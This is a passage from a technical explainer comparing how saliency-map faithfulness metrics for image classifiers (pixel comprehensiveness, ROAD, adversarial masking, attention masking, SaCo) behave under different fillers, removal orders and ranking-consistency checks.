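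Rong and colleagues measured the leak by training a network on the masks alone, with no pixel values, for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. Its accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network given the full images. The masks that leaked the most information came from IG-SG, a version of integrated gradients that averages over noisy copies of the image.

A leak keeps accuracy high as pixels are removed, which makes a map look worse in MoRF order, where accuracy should fall, and better in LeRF order, where it should stay high. When Rong and colleagues replaced the removed pixels with a constant value and retrained, IG-SG was indeed the worst of four related methods in MoRF order and the best in LeRF order.

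Their solution, *noisy linear imputation*, makes the holes hard to find. It assumes that each missing pixel is a weighted mean of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

If the direct neighbours of a missing pixel add up to 440 and its diagonal neighbours also add up to 440, the pixel gets 440/6 + 440/12 = 110. When neighbouring pixels are missing as well, their equations share unknowns, so a computer solves them together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't detect the filled pixels by checking whether they fit the formula. The complete evaluation, called *remove and debias* (ROAD), fills pixels this way and does not retrain the model.

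Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods under both removal orders and calculated the rank correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. They also compared the rankings with and without retraining.

| Rankings compared | Constant filler | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| MoRF and LeRF, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
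| With and without retraining, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 |

IG-SG moved to first place among the four related methods in both removal orders. Since retraining no longer changed the rankings much, Rong and colleagues recommend leaving it out. Skipping it cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

The second row matters most for pixel comprehensiveness, which uses the original model. A leak through the mask is a less convincing explanation there, because a model that never trained on masks has not learned to use them. It might recognise an elephant-shaped outline, but the constant filler probably just damaged the prediction more than the imputation did.

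With a correlation of 0.58, the two removal orders still disagree considerably. Rong and colleagues point out that full agreement may not be desirable, since a method could be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels. Interactions between patches can also make the orders disagree for legitimate reasons, as in the four-patch models. A filler that increases agreement has probably removed some error, but agreement alone doesn't prove it.

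### What each filler destroys and what it leaks

No replacement value removes a pixel's information without adding something of its own. The table compares the common choices.

| Filler | What it destroys | What it adds or leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Colour and texture | Hard edges and a clear outline of the mask |
| Mean colour | Colour and texture | A clear outline, usually with less contrast |
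| Blur | Fine detail | Coarse shapes and colours of the original, and the outline |
| Random pixel values from other images | Colour and texture | Strong noise, but a less visible outline |
| Noisy linear imputation | Texture inside large holes | Much of the original content in small holes |
| Generated content | Depends on the generator | Possibly new evidence for the class |

Blurring pixels alters them less than replacing them with grey, so it also removes less information. This may be why the earlier spaniel photograph kept a much higher probability with the blurred filler. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* prefers values drawn at random from the training images, because the position of the surviving pixels is easy to see against a blur or a mean colour. It also warns that a perfect inpainter, a program that fills holes with realistic content, would add information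 about the class. If an inpainter is given an elephant's trunk and paints the rest of the elephant, the classifier's answer no longer shows whether the trunk was enough to identify the elephant.

Realistic content doesn't necessarily preserve the prediction either. Hase and colleagues tried averaging a text classifier's output over plausible words from a language model, and accuracy was often more than 10 points lower than with the best alternative. They take this as a sign that the inputs were further from the training data. The new words may also have been evidence for a different answer, as when the language model fills the gap in "The film was ___" with "dull".

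Noisy linear imputation is especially limited in the later LeRF steps. Apart from the noise, the values it fills in must lie between the lowest and highest surviving values around the hole. When only the elephant's head is left, it therefore spreads the colours at the head's edge over the rest of the picture. The result has no hard border but still looks nothing like a photograph. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* similarly says that the approach doesn't work if very few features remain.

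### Replacing pixels with adversarial values

Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, avoid both constants and interpolation. Their method, *adversarial information masking*, first makes a second version of the whole image that misleads the model. It starts with a slightly perturbed copy and changes it in ten small steps, each in the direction that increases the model's error, while keeping every change within a fixed limit. They set the limit so that accuracy falls to roughly the level of guessing when the second version replaces the whole image. To "remove" a pixel, the evaluator copies its value from the second version:

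$$x' = (1 - M) \odot x + M \odot x^{\text{adv}}$$

where $M$ is 1 for removed pixels and 0 for the others, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel.

Hsieh and colleagues compared adversarial values with zeros and with an extended version of the ROAD imputation, on three datasets each of images, sounds and EEG recordings, which measure electrical activity in the brain. One of their checks was the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves for random maps, which should be zero. On images, it was 0.000 for adversarial values, −0.001 for zeros and 0.022 for the ROAD imputation. Zeros did worse on some of the EEG tests, where the area was 0.126 when the evaluator removed stretches of time.

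For images, then, this check gives no reason to prefer adversarial values to zeros. The check is also weak, because the expected area is zero for any filler, however much damage the filler does. Nonzero areas must come from chance or from details of the procedure.

The other check was the rank correlation between the two removal orders, averaged over removal levels up to 50%. Adversarial values had the highest correlation in 30 of 48 combinations of data and model. On images, they led in five of nine:

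| Image data | Zeros | Interpolation | Adversarial values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford pets | −0.43 to 0.09 | 0.51 to 0.62 | 0.48 to 0.70 |
| ImageNet | −0.62 to −0.31 | 0.76 to 0.82 | 0.49 to 0.61 |
| Brain MRI | −0.50 to 0.36 | −0.02 to 0.53 | 0.54 to 0.64 |

Each range covers three convolutional networks. Interpolation beat zeros in all nine cases, which supports Rong and colleagues' main finding with larger images and different networks. Interpolation did better than adversarial values on all three ImageNet networks but worse on all three brain MRI networks.

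An adversarial filler makes only limited changes to the pixels, so much of the original content may still be there. A large fall shows that altering the low-ranked pixels can mislead the model, but not that the model needed them. The sky behind an elephant could contain no evidence and still be a good place for an attack. This seems like a serious drawback for a LeRF test, which is meant to check whether the sky is dispensable.

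### Speckled maps and solid regions

The damage from a filler depends on whether the removed pixels form solid regions or are scattered across the image. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* argues that scattered scores should help a map in LeRF order. It compares two maps for a photograph of a ship, the scattered one mentioned earlier and one with its high scores on the ship. Removing all the low-scored pixels erases the entire sky under the second map but leaves a few pixels of everything under the first, so the model may still recognise the scene. In MoRF order, the scattered map does worse for the same reason.

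This argument holds only if the model can make sense of scattered pixels, and with a constant filler it often can't. As in the earlier speckle example, the damage then improves the scattered map's score in MoRF order and worsens it in LeRF order, the opposite of the ship example.

The results of Hsieh and colleagues show which effect is stronger. The table gives averages over their image datasets and networks for removal of 5% to 50% of the pixels. They scaled accuracy so that 1 is the accuracy on intact images and 0 the accuracy on fully overwritten ones. The MoRF columns show how far accuracy falls and the LeRF columns show how much remains, so higher is better in every column. Grad-CAM produces smooth maps, while integrated gradients usually produces speckled ones.

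| Map | Zeros, MoRF | Zeros, LeRF | Interpolation, MoRF | Interpolation, LeRF | Adversarial, MoRF | Adversarial, LeRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.762 | 0.788 | 0.800 | 0.783 | 0.724 | 0.808 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.843 | 0.542 | 0.702 | 0.724 | 0.672 | 0.721 |
| Random | 0.763 | 0.226 | 0.535 | 0.487 | 0.527 | 0.473 |

When removed pixels are replaced with zeros, integrated gradients beats Grad-CAM in MoRF order but loses by a wide margin in LeRF order, and even random maps match Grad-CAM in MoRF order. With either of the other fillers, Grad-CAM is ahead in both orders. This is strong evidence that speckle and a constant filler together can produce contradictory results. It also makes filler damage a more likely explanation for the SaCo paper's conflicting results for integrated gradients in the two orders. However, Wu and colleagues tested transformers in that paper,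 while the results here are averages over convolutional networks.

Interpolation reduces Grad-CAM's lead in LeRF order from 0.246 to 0.059. This is probably partly because interpolation damages the image less and partly because it restores too much of the removed information. It can restore much of that information when the missing pixels have visible neighbours, as with the random 10% of pixels in the earlier SEAMS test. A speckled map may therefore score too badly with a constant filler and too well with interpolation.

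A map's smoothness can still affect its score after retraining. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 and found that two methods with smooth maps did slightly better than its own, InputIBA. Smoothing InputIBA's maps removed the difference. The 2026 workshop version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in both ROAR and ROAD. An evaluator comparing a smooth map with a speckled one could check for this bias by smoothing the speckled map and rerunning the test.

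### Removing patches inside a transformer

A Vision Transformer lets the evaluator remove a patch without painting over it. The network turns each patch into a token, and in every layer each token collects information from the others in proportion to its attention weights. In *attention masking*, the evaluator sets the weights on the removed tokens to zero, so no other token receives information from them. The evaluator can also drop the tokens before the first layer. The two methods give the same result if the tokens already carry their positions and the network reads its prediction from a separate class token.

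Neither option needs a filler colour or creates artificial edges inside the picture. For text, Hase and colleagues found attention masking to be one of the two least disruptive of five ways to remove words. Deleting the words outright did worse, by up to 4.7 points of accuracy in one comparison, perhaps because the remaining words move up to fill the gap, which image patches don't have to do.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* tested how much the removal method affects the score for breast MRI. Its model passes slices of a scan through a Vision Transformer, combines the results and classifies the breast as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The test set was 116 of the dataset's 1,022 scans. The study removed patches in steps of 5%, starting with the most salient, and averaged the model's confidence over the steps. It compared attention masking with filling the patches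 with one of three values: the lowest intensity in each scan, or one of two values outside the range of the test scans, which it calls black and white. The table shows the scores for random maps and four of the saliency methods tested, where lower is better.

| Map | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
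| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

When black replaces the removed pixels, even random removal leaves the model with an average confidence of 0.355, about the same as guessing among three classes. A black patch seems to ruin the prediction wherever it is, so the test can hardly distinguish a good map from a random one. With attention masking, the best maps beat random ones by 0.176.

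The replacement strategy changes the distance between the methods and random maps more than it changes the ranking of the methods. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout take the first two places in every column, and the differences between them are well within the confidence intervals. The numbers therefore do not fully support the study's conclusion that the ranking depends strongly on the replacement strategy. Attention masking has a smaller advantage over a sensible filler than over an extreme one, since replacing patches with the lowest intensity already puts Grad-CAM 0.153 ahead of random. The study did not test replacing patches with the mean value, which the SaCo paper uses.

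The study compared the four strategies only in MoRF order. For the other direction, it ran an insertion test with attention masking, in which Grad-CAM scored 0.637 and random maps 0.505. Because insertion and pixel comprehensiveness are equivalent, Grad-CAM would score 0.13 lower than random maps on pixel comprehensiveness, where lower is better. The effect of black or white patches on that difference is unknown. The model was also right in only 57% of cases, and the study questions whether its ranking would hold for stronger models.

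Attention masking removes only whole patches and doesn't work for convolutional networks. It needs no filler, but a handful of tokens may still be out of distribution for a transformer trained on complete images. The positions of the remaining tokens still reveal the shape of the mask.

### Subtracting the score of random removal

A much cheaper correction leaves the filler alone and subtracts the damage that random removal does. Stammer and colleagues describe their comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores as relative measures, and a random baseline is a simple way to make pixel comprehensiveness relative:

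$$\text{PC}_{\text{relative}} = \text{PC}_{\text{map}} - \text{PC}_{\text{random}}$$

The second term is the average score of several random maps of the same image, computed with the same steps and filler. A negative result means the map did better than chance. In the additive elephant photograph, the correct ranking scores 0.24 − 0.425 = −0.185, and the reversed ranking scores 0.61 − 0.425 = 0.185. The subtraction cancels the contribution of the blank image and any other damage that affects all maps equally.

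Subtracting the score of random maps can't cancel damage that depends on the shape of the mask. Random maps remove scattered pixels, so their score includes the full effect of speckle, while a smooth map's score includes very little of it. In the results of Hsieh and colleagues, Grad-CAM is 0.56 ahead of random maps in LeRF order when removed pixels are set to zero, but only 0.30 ahead when they are interpolated. Much of its apparent lead with zeros therefore comes from the damage speckle does to the network's predictions.

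A fairer baseline would have the same texture as the map under test. For a map made of patches, the evaluator can remove random patches instead of random pixels. For a smooth map, a good choice is Grabska-Barwińska's control, which uses the same method's maps of other images.

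## Does the test tell good saliency maps from bad ones?

Pixel comprehensiveness usually gives random noise a worse score than a smooth, sensible map, although part of that difference comes from the texture of the noise. There is much less evidence that it ranks serious explanation methods correctly. Nobody knows the true saliency map of a real network, so researchers rely on indirect checks, such as whether a test gives a meaningless map a bad score and whether it ranks methods the same way when the images or network change.

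### The SaCo experiments

Wu and colleagues tested ten explanation methods with pixel comprehensiveness, the three MoRF metrics and their own metric, SaCo. They applied the methods to three Vision Transformers (ViT-B, ViT-L and DeiT-B) on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They removed pixels in steps of 10% and averaged each method's scores over the three networks.

They also scored *random attribution*, which gives every pixel a random number. The resulting map contains no information about the network, so a sound metric should rank random attribution below any method whose maps contain some. Yet on the older metrics, random attribution did about as well as published methods and beat some of them, including Partial LRP, Transformer Attribution and ATTCAT.

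Wu and colleagues discuss this result for the older metrics as a group, but it probably applies more to the MoRF metrics than to pixel comprehensiveness. Random attribution produces speckle, while many of the ten methods score patches and so produce smoother maps. With a constant filler, speckle improves a map's AOPC but worsens its pixel comprehensiveness.

Hsieh and colleagues' image results fit this explanation. When removed pixels were set to zero, random maps matched Grad-CAM in MoRF order but did far worse in LeRF order. Some of that gap comes from the speckle that random maps leave in the image, so beating random attribution is weak evidence that a smooth map is faithful.

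### First on three metrics, last on the fourth

On all three datasets, integrated gradients ranked first on AOPC, AUC and the log-odds score, and last on pixel comprehensiveness. The charts by Wu and colleagues label the best and worst score on each metric, which shows how large the reversal was.

| Dataset | AOPC, worst map | AOPC, integrated gradients | Pixel comprehensiveness, best map | Pixel comprehensiveness, integrated gradients |
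|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.325 | 0.681 | 0.266 | 0.690 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.525 | 0.787 | 0.436 | 0.789 |
| ImageNet | 0.335 | 0.523 | 0.210 | 0.533 |

Wu and colleagues take the reversal as evidence that cumulative metrics are inconsistent, because the verdict depends on the removal order. But the scores for integrated gradients are roughly what one would expect from a random map. Removing its lowest-ranked pixels first was about as harmful as removing its highest-ranked pixels first, and the area between the two curves was −0.010, −0.002 and −0.009 on the three datasets.

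In an additive model, AOPC and pixel comprehensiveness add up to the total fall, which can't exceed 1. Here they add up to 1.37, 1.58 and 1.06. Removing pixels in the order given by integrated gradients must have caused large falls at the intermediate steps. Speckle is the most likely cause, though interactions between parts of the picture could have the same effect.

An evaluator who used only MoRF metrics would have picked integrated gradients as the best of the ten methods. Pixel comprehensiveness was useful evidence against that choice. But ranking integrated gradients last may be too harsh, since its LeRF result improved greatly when Hsieh and colleagues used a less damaging filler.

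### What goes wrong in cumulative removal

Wu and colleagues blame these problems on cumulative removal, which mixes the effects of successive groups of pixels. In MoRF order, the evaluator removes the sky after the elephant, so the test never measures how much the sky matters in the intact photograph. LeRF order has the reverse problem, because the evaluator removes the elephant's body from a picture that has already lost its background.

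Their second complaint is that cumulative tests use only the order of the scores. A map that gives the body 0.90 and the sky 0.10 indicates a much larger difference in importance than one that gives them 0.51 and 0.49. But if both maps rank the pixels identically, they get the same pixel comprehensiveness score.

The bird photograph from earlier illustrates the first complaint. All three maps had a high AOPC because ViT-B's confidence collapsed early whichever map set the order. Wu and colleagues then split the pixels into ten equal groups by salience and removed each group separately. For Transformer Attribution, the effects of the groups closely followed their salience. For raw attention, which uses the attention weights of the last layer, the third to sixth groups had almost no effect. For random attribution, all ten groups had similar effects. This comparison used AOPC, so it doesn't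 show that LeRF order is equally uninformative.

### How SaCo works

An evaluator calculates the *Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient* (SaCo) for a single image as follows:

1. Sort the pixels by saliency and divide them into $K$ groups of equal size, $G_1$ to $G_K$, from the most salient to the least.
2. Add up the scores in each group to get its salience, $s(G_i)$.
3. Starting from the intact image each time, replace only that group with the image's mean value, and record the fall in the probability of the predicted class, $\Delta_i$.
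4. Compare every pair of groups. If the more salient group causes a fall at least as large as the other's, add the difference in their salience to the total. If not, subtract it.
5. Divide the total by the sum of all the differences.

In symbols,

$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \sigma_{ij}\,[s(G_i) - s(G_j)]}{\sum_{i<j} [s(G_i) - s(G_j)]}, \qquad \sigma_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Delta_i \geq \Delta_j \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

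The score ranges from −1, when every comparison fails, to 1, when every comparison succeeds. A random map's expected score is zero because each comparison is equally likely to fail or succeed.

In the additive elephant photograph, the correct order is head, body, grass and sky. Suppose two maps both make the mistake of ranking the grass above the body:

| | Head | Grass | Body | Sky | SaCo | Pixel comprehensiveness |
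|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First map | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| Second map | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.28 |

Five of the six comparisons succeed for each map. The failed one has a weight of 0.1 out of 1.9 in the first map and 0.5 out of 2.6 in the second. Pixel comprehensiveness gives both maps the same score, but SaCo gives the second a lower score because its saliency values differ more between the wrongly ordered pair.

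With ten groups, SaCo takes ten extra model runs, the same as pixel comprehensiveness. Its clearest advantage seems to be that each altered image keeps 90% of its pixels, which avoids the nearly blank images that make the later LeRF steps hard to interpret.

The number of groups has a large effect on the scores, however. The table gives averages over the three transformers on ImageNet.

| Method | $K = 5$ | $K = 10$ | $K = 20$ |
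|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-MM | 0.6041 | 0.4558 | 0.3651 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.5680 | 0.3902 | 0.2906 |
| ATTCAT | 0.3178 | 0.3629 | 0.3617 |
| Partial LRP | 0.4628 | 0.3066 | 0.2282 |
| Rollout | 0.3372 | 0.2453 | 0.1956 |
| Raw attention | 0.3200 | 0.1835 | 0.1411 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.1585 | 0.1647 | 0.1785 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1659 | 0.1142 | 0.1000 |
| Conservative LRP | 0.0544 | 0.0155 | −0.0201 |
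| LRP | 0.0246 | 0.0120 | 0.0054 |

Transformer-MM, which combines attention weights with their gradients across layers, stays first but loses about 40% of its score between 5 and 20 groups. A score of 0.4 therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports the number of groups, $K$. Smaller groups have smaller effects, which probably leaves more of the comparisons to chance. Wu and colleagues also found a correlation of only 0.61 between SaCo results with 5 groups and those with 10.

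### Is SaCo a better judge?

Random attribution scored near zero on SaCo on all three datasets, while most of the ten methods scored above zero. Wu and colleagues present this as evidence that SaCo captures faithfulness, but random maps score near zero because of how SaCo compares pairs, and a much worse metric could have the same property. For example, random maps would still score zero on average if an evaluator replaced each group's effect on the prediction with the group's average brightness. The area between the LeRF and MoRF curves also has an expected value of zero for random maps, so an evaluator can keep cumulative removal and still have a fixed reference point.

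Wu and colleagues' correlation analysis has a similar weakness. SaCo's rankings of individual images had correlations of only 0.18 to 0.22 with those of the older metrics, whose average correlation with one another was 0.4764. Wu and colleagues conclude that SaCo measures something the older metrics don't. That may be true, but the low correlation shows only that SaCo is different, since a noisy metric would also correlate poorly with the others.

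The older metrics can agree for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. Three of them use the same altered images. AOPC and pixel comprehensiveness also depend on the model's confidence on the original image, whereas SaCo only compares falls in confidence within an image. Some of the 0.4764 agreement may therefore come from differences between the images rather than the quality of the maps.

The third piece of evidence is an experiment on attention-based methods. With ten groups, raw attention from the last layer scored 0.1835 on SaCo. Combining attention across layers raised this to 0.2453, adding gradients instead raised it to 0.3783, and doing both raised it to 0.4558. Wu and colleagues conclude that gradients and information from several layers make explanations more faithful, and that SaCo must capture faithfulness because this result matches intuition. The argument is close to circular,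 since it uses SaCo to show that the designs are better and then uses that result to show that SaCo works. It would be stronger if something other than SaCo had established which design was more faithful.

Removing each group on its own also creates a problem that cumulative removal partly avoids. Suppose either of two object patches is enough for the prediction, as in one of the earlier four-patch models. Removing any one patch leaves the probability at 0.9, so all four falls are zero. SaCo counts ties as successes, so even a map that ranks both background patches above both object patches gets a perfect 1. Pixel comprehensiveness gives that map 0.48 and a correct one 0.16, because with the wrong map, cumulative removal takes away both object patches before the background. Exact ties are unlikely in a real network, but if the falls were nearly equal, tiny differences between them would decide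 the SaCo score.

SaCo does better when the model needs both object patches. If the saliency scores are evenly spaced, SaCo is 1 for the map that ranks both object patches first and 0.4 for the map that ranks one first and the other last. Pixel comprehensiveness also distinguishes these two maps.

SaCo also uses a constant filler, so speckle can still distort its results. It is a reasonable supplement to pixel comprehensiveness, but the experiments don't show that it is better at identifying which map is right.

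### Do different images give the same ranking?

If a metric measures a stable difference between saliency methods, it should rank them similarly from one image to the next. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett et al.) checks this with a technique from psychological testing that measures how consistently several raters judge the same things. It treats each image as a rater that ranks the saliency methods.

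A common measure of the agreement is *Krippendorff's alpha*:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means that every image produces the same ranking, and an alpha of 0 means that the images agree no more than chance would predict. Tomsett and colleagues found that both the filler and the removal order had a large influence on the scores.

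Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, extended this work to eight datasets, with 256 correctly classified images from each. They tested more than a dozen explanation methods on convolutional networks, using LeRF removal as one of their metrics. Most metrics had low ranking consistency, so how methods rank on a few images is a poor predictor of how they rank on the next one. The ranking also changed from dataset to dataset. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, most methods beat a random map on nearly every metric. On several of the harder datasets, coarse maps did better on some metrics and finely detailed maps on others.

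Gevaert and colleagues' LeRF test covers only the first steps of pixel comprehensiveness, because they removed at most 15% of the pixels to keep the images close to the originals. They also measured the logit instead of the probability. Their insertion test covers the last steps. If the 15% limit applied there too, its images are missing at least 85% of their pixels.

The insertion tests had much lower ranking consistency than other metrics on all or almost all of the datasets. They could also be more sensitive to the filler. On ImageNet, the correlation between scores with the mean colour and scores with random pixel values was 0.82 for LeRF removal but only 0.54 for insertion. The correlation between scores with the mean colour and scores with a blur was 0.83 for LeRF removal and 0.89 for insertion. These results suggest that the late steps are the least dependable part of pixel comprehensiveness,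 at least when the filler adds strong noise.

Gevaert and colleagues also report that the MoRF and LeRF versions of a test are largely redundant, and suggest computing only one of them to save time. They calculated the correlation between the two versions across images for each method, then averaged over the methods. A method could do well on the same images in both orders and still rank first among its competitors in one order and last in the other, so their result is compatible with the reversal for integrated gradients. It is also a weak reason to drop the LeRF test when the aim is to compare methods.

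High consistency would not prove that a metric is valid either. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) shows this with metrics that remove no pixels. The test joins four photographs into a square, two from the class to be explained and two from other classes, and checks where a map puts its positive and negative scores. *Precision* is the share of the positive scores on the two photographs of the right class. *Sensitivity* compares the positive and negative scores on those two photographs.

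For ResNet-50, precision ranked eight explanation methods consistently when the classes were tabby cats and sports cars, with an alpha of 0.88. Alpha fell to 0.71 on 10,000 mosaics drawn from all of ImageNet, and to 0.25 on mosaics of two similar breeds of mountain dog. For the smaller VGG11 network, alpha was 0.56, 0.56 and 0.14 on the same three sets. A metric's reliability can therefore depend heavily on the network and the images.

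On the mountain dogs, sensitivity ranked the four methods that produce negative scores very consistently, with an alpha of 0.98, compared with only 0.24 for precision. This is probably because some methods rarely assign negative scores, so they get a high sensitivity on almost any mosaic. The ranking is therefore stable but reveals little about whether the maps highlight the right photographs. Pixel comprehensiveness could also be consistent without being informative if it always favoured smooth maps.

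Fresz and colleagues tested integrated gradients without using LeRF. The method scored close to chance on most of their metrics, though its precision was better than chance for the cats and cars. Their tests didn't remove any pixels, so speckle damage can't explain the low scores. These scores give some independent support to the poor LeRF result, although the networks were convolutional and Wu and colleagues tested transformers.

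### Do different networks give the same ranking?

Duan and colleagues compared rankings of eight methods across three networks and three datasets, in both removal orders. They used Spearman's rank correlation and called correlations above 0.8 strong.

| What changed | Strong correlations |
|---|---|
| The network | 2 of 18 |
| The dataset | 5 of 18 |
| The removal order | 0 of 9 |

The first two rows include both orders. In LeRF order alone, only one of nine comparisons between networks showed a strong correlation, the one between ResNet-18 and Inception-v4 on food photographs.

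The threshold is fairly strict for a list of eight methods. Two rankings that are identical except for a swap between the first and fourth methods have a correlation of only 0.79. The table therefore doesn't show that the rankings were unrelated, and Duan and colleagues classed some of the other correlations as moderate. But a swap between first and fourth place matters to anyone choosing a method. Replacing the constant filler with the ROAD imputation didn't help, as none of the correlations among the four cases they tried with it were strong.

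Rankings were much more stable when the network stayed the same and only the amount of training changed. For a ResNet-18 trained on satellite images, Duan and colleagues found that the LeRF ranking after 200 rounds of training differed in one place from the rankings after 100 and 150 rounds, and in two places from the ranking after 50. So the LeRF ranking reflects something persistent about the combination of method and network, rather than only noise.

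It is less clear what that something is. Some methods may really be more faithful for certain networks, in which case the rankings should change. Alternatively, some networks may cope better with missing pixels. A method whose maps remove pixels in a less damaging pattern would then keep its advantage throughout training. The ranking would be equally stable in either case.

Integrated gradients comes second of eight on the leaderboard that Duan and colleagues merged from 26 rankings, but it comes last on pixel comprehensiveness and performs near chance in the mosaic study. The placings aren't directly comparable, because the leaderboard counts MoRF and LeRF rankings equally and includes only convolutional networks. A merged ranking is also a poor guide for a developer with one particular network, because it averages over the differences that matter to that developer. The averages over three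 transformers in the SaCo experiments have the same problem.

### Harder controls than random noise

*An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision* (Stassin, Englebert et al.) compares nine real saliency methods with three worthless maps, none of which depends on the network. One is random attribution, another is a Sobel filter, which marks the edges in a picture, and the third is a *centred Gaussian*, a smooth blob in the middle that is the same for every image. The paper scores all twelve with 14 metrics, six of them for faithfulness, on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 2,000 from CIFAR-10.

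None of the six faithfulness metrics consistently ranked all three worthless maps near the bottom. Two MoRF tests, one that removes pixels and one that removes patches, ranked random maps well on ResNet-50. This agrees with the complaint by Wu and colleagues and shows that the problem also occurs in convolutional networks.

Stassin and colleagues also looked for redundant metrics, meaning pairs that agree on which method is better in about 95% of pairwise comparisons. They found such pairs among the complexity and robustness metrics but none among the faithfulness metrics. Two faithfulness metrics can therefore rank different methods first, so an evaluator's choice of which one to report can affect the result.

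Removing patches instead of pixels made the ranking less dependent on the filler. Across four fillers, the rankings from the patch test all had correlations above 0.85 with one another, while some correlations for the pixel test were below 0.2. This is a good reason to remove whole patches in LeRF tests too, although random maps still ranked well in MoRF order when patches were removed.

The study did not include a LeRF test, where its controls would probably perform differently. Random maps should do badly because of speckle damage. The centred Gaussian could do very well, even though it is made without using the photograph or the network. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, and a LeRF test of this map would remove a solid border first and the centre last, so an elephant in the middle of the frame would stay visible through most of the steps. A method that beats random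 maps but not the centred Gaussian on pixel comprehensiveness may reflect no more than where the subject of a photograph usually is.
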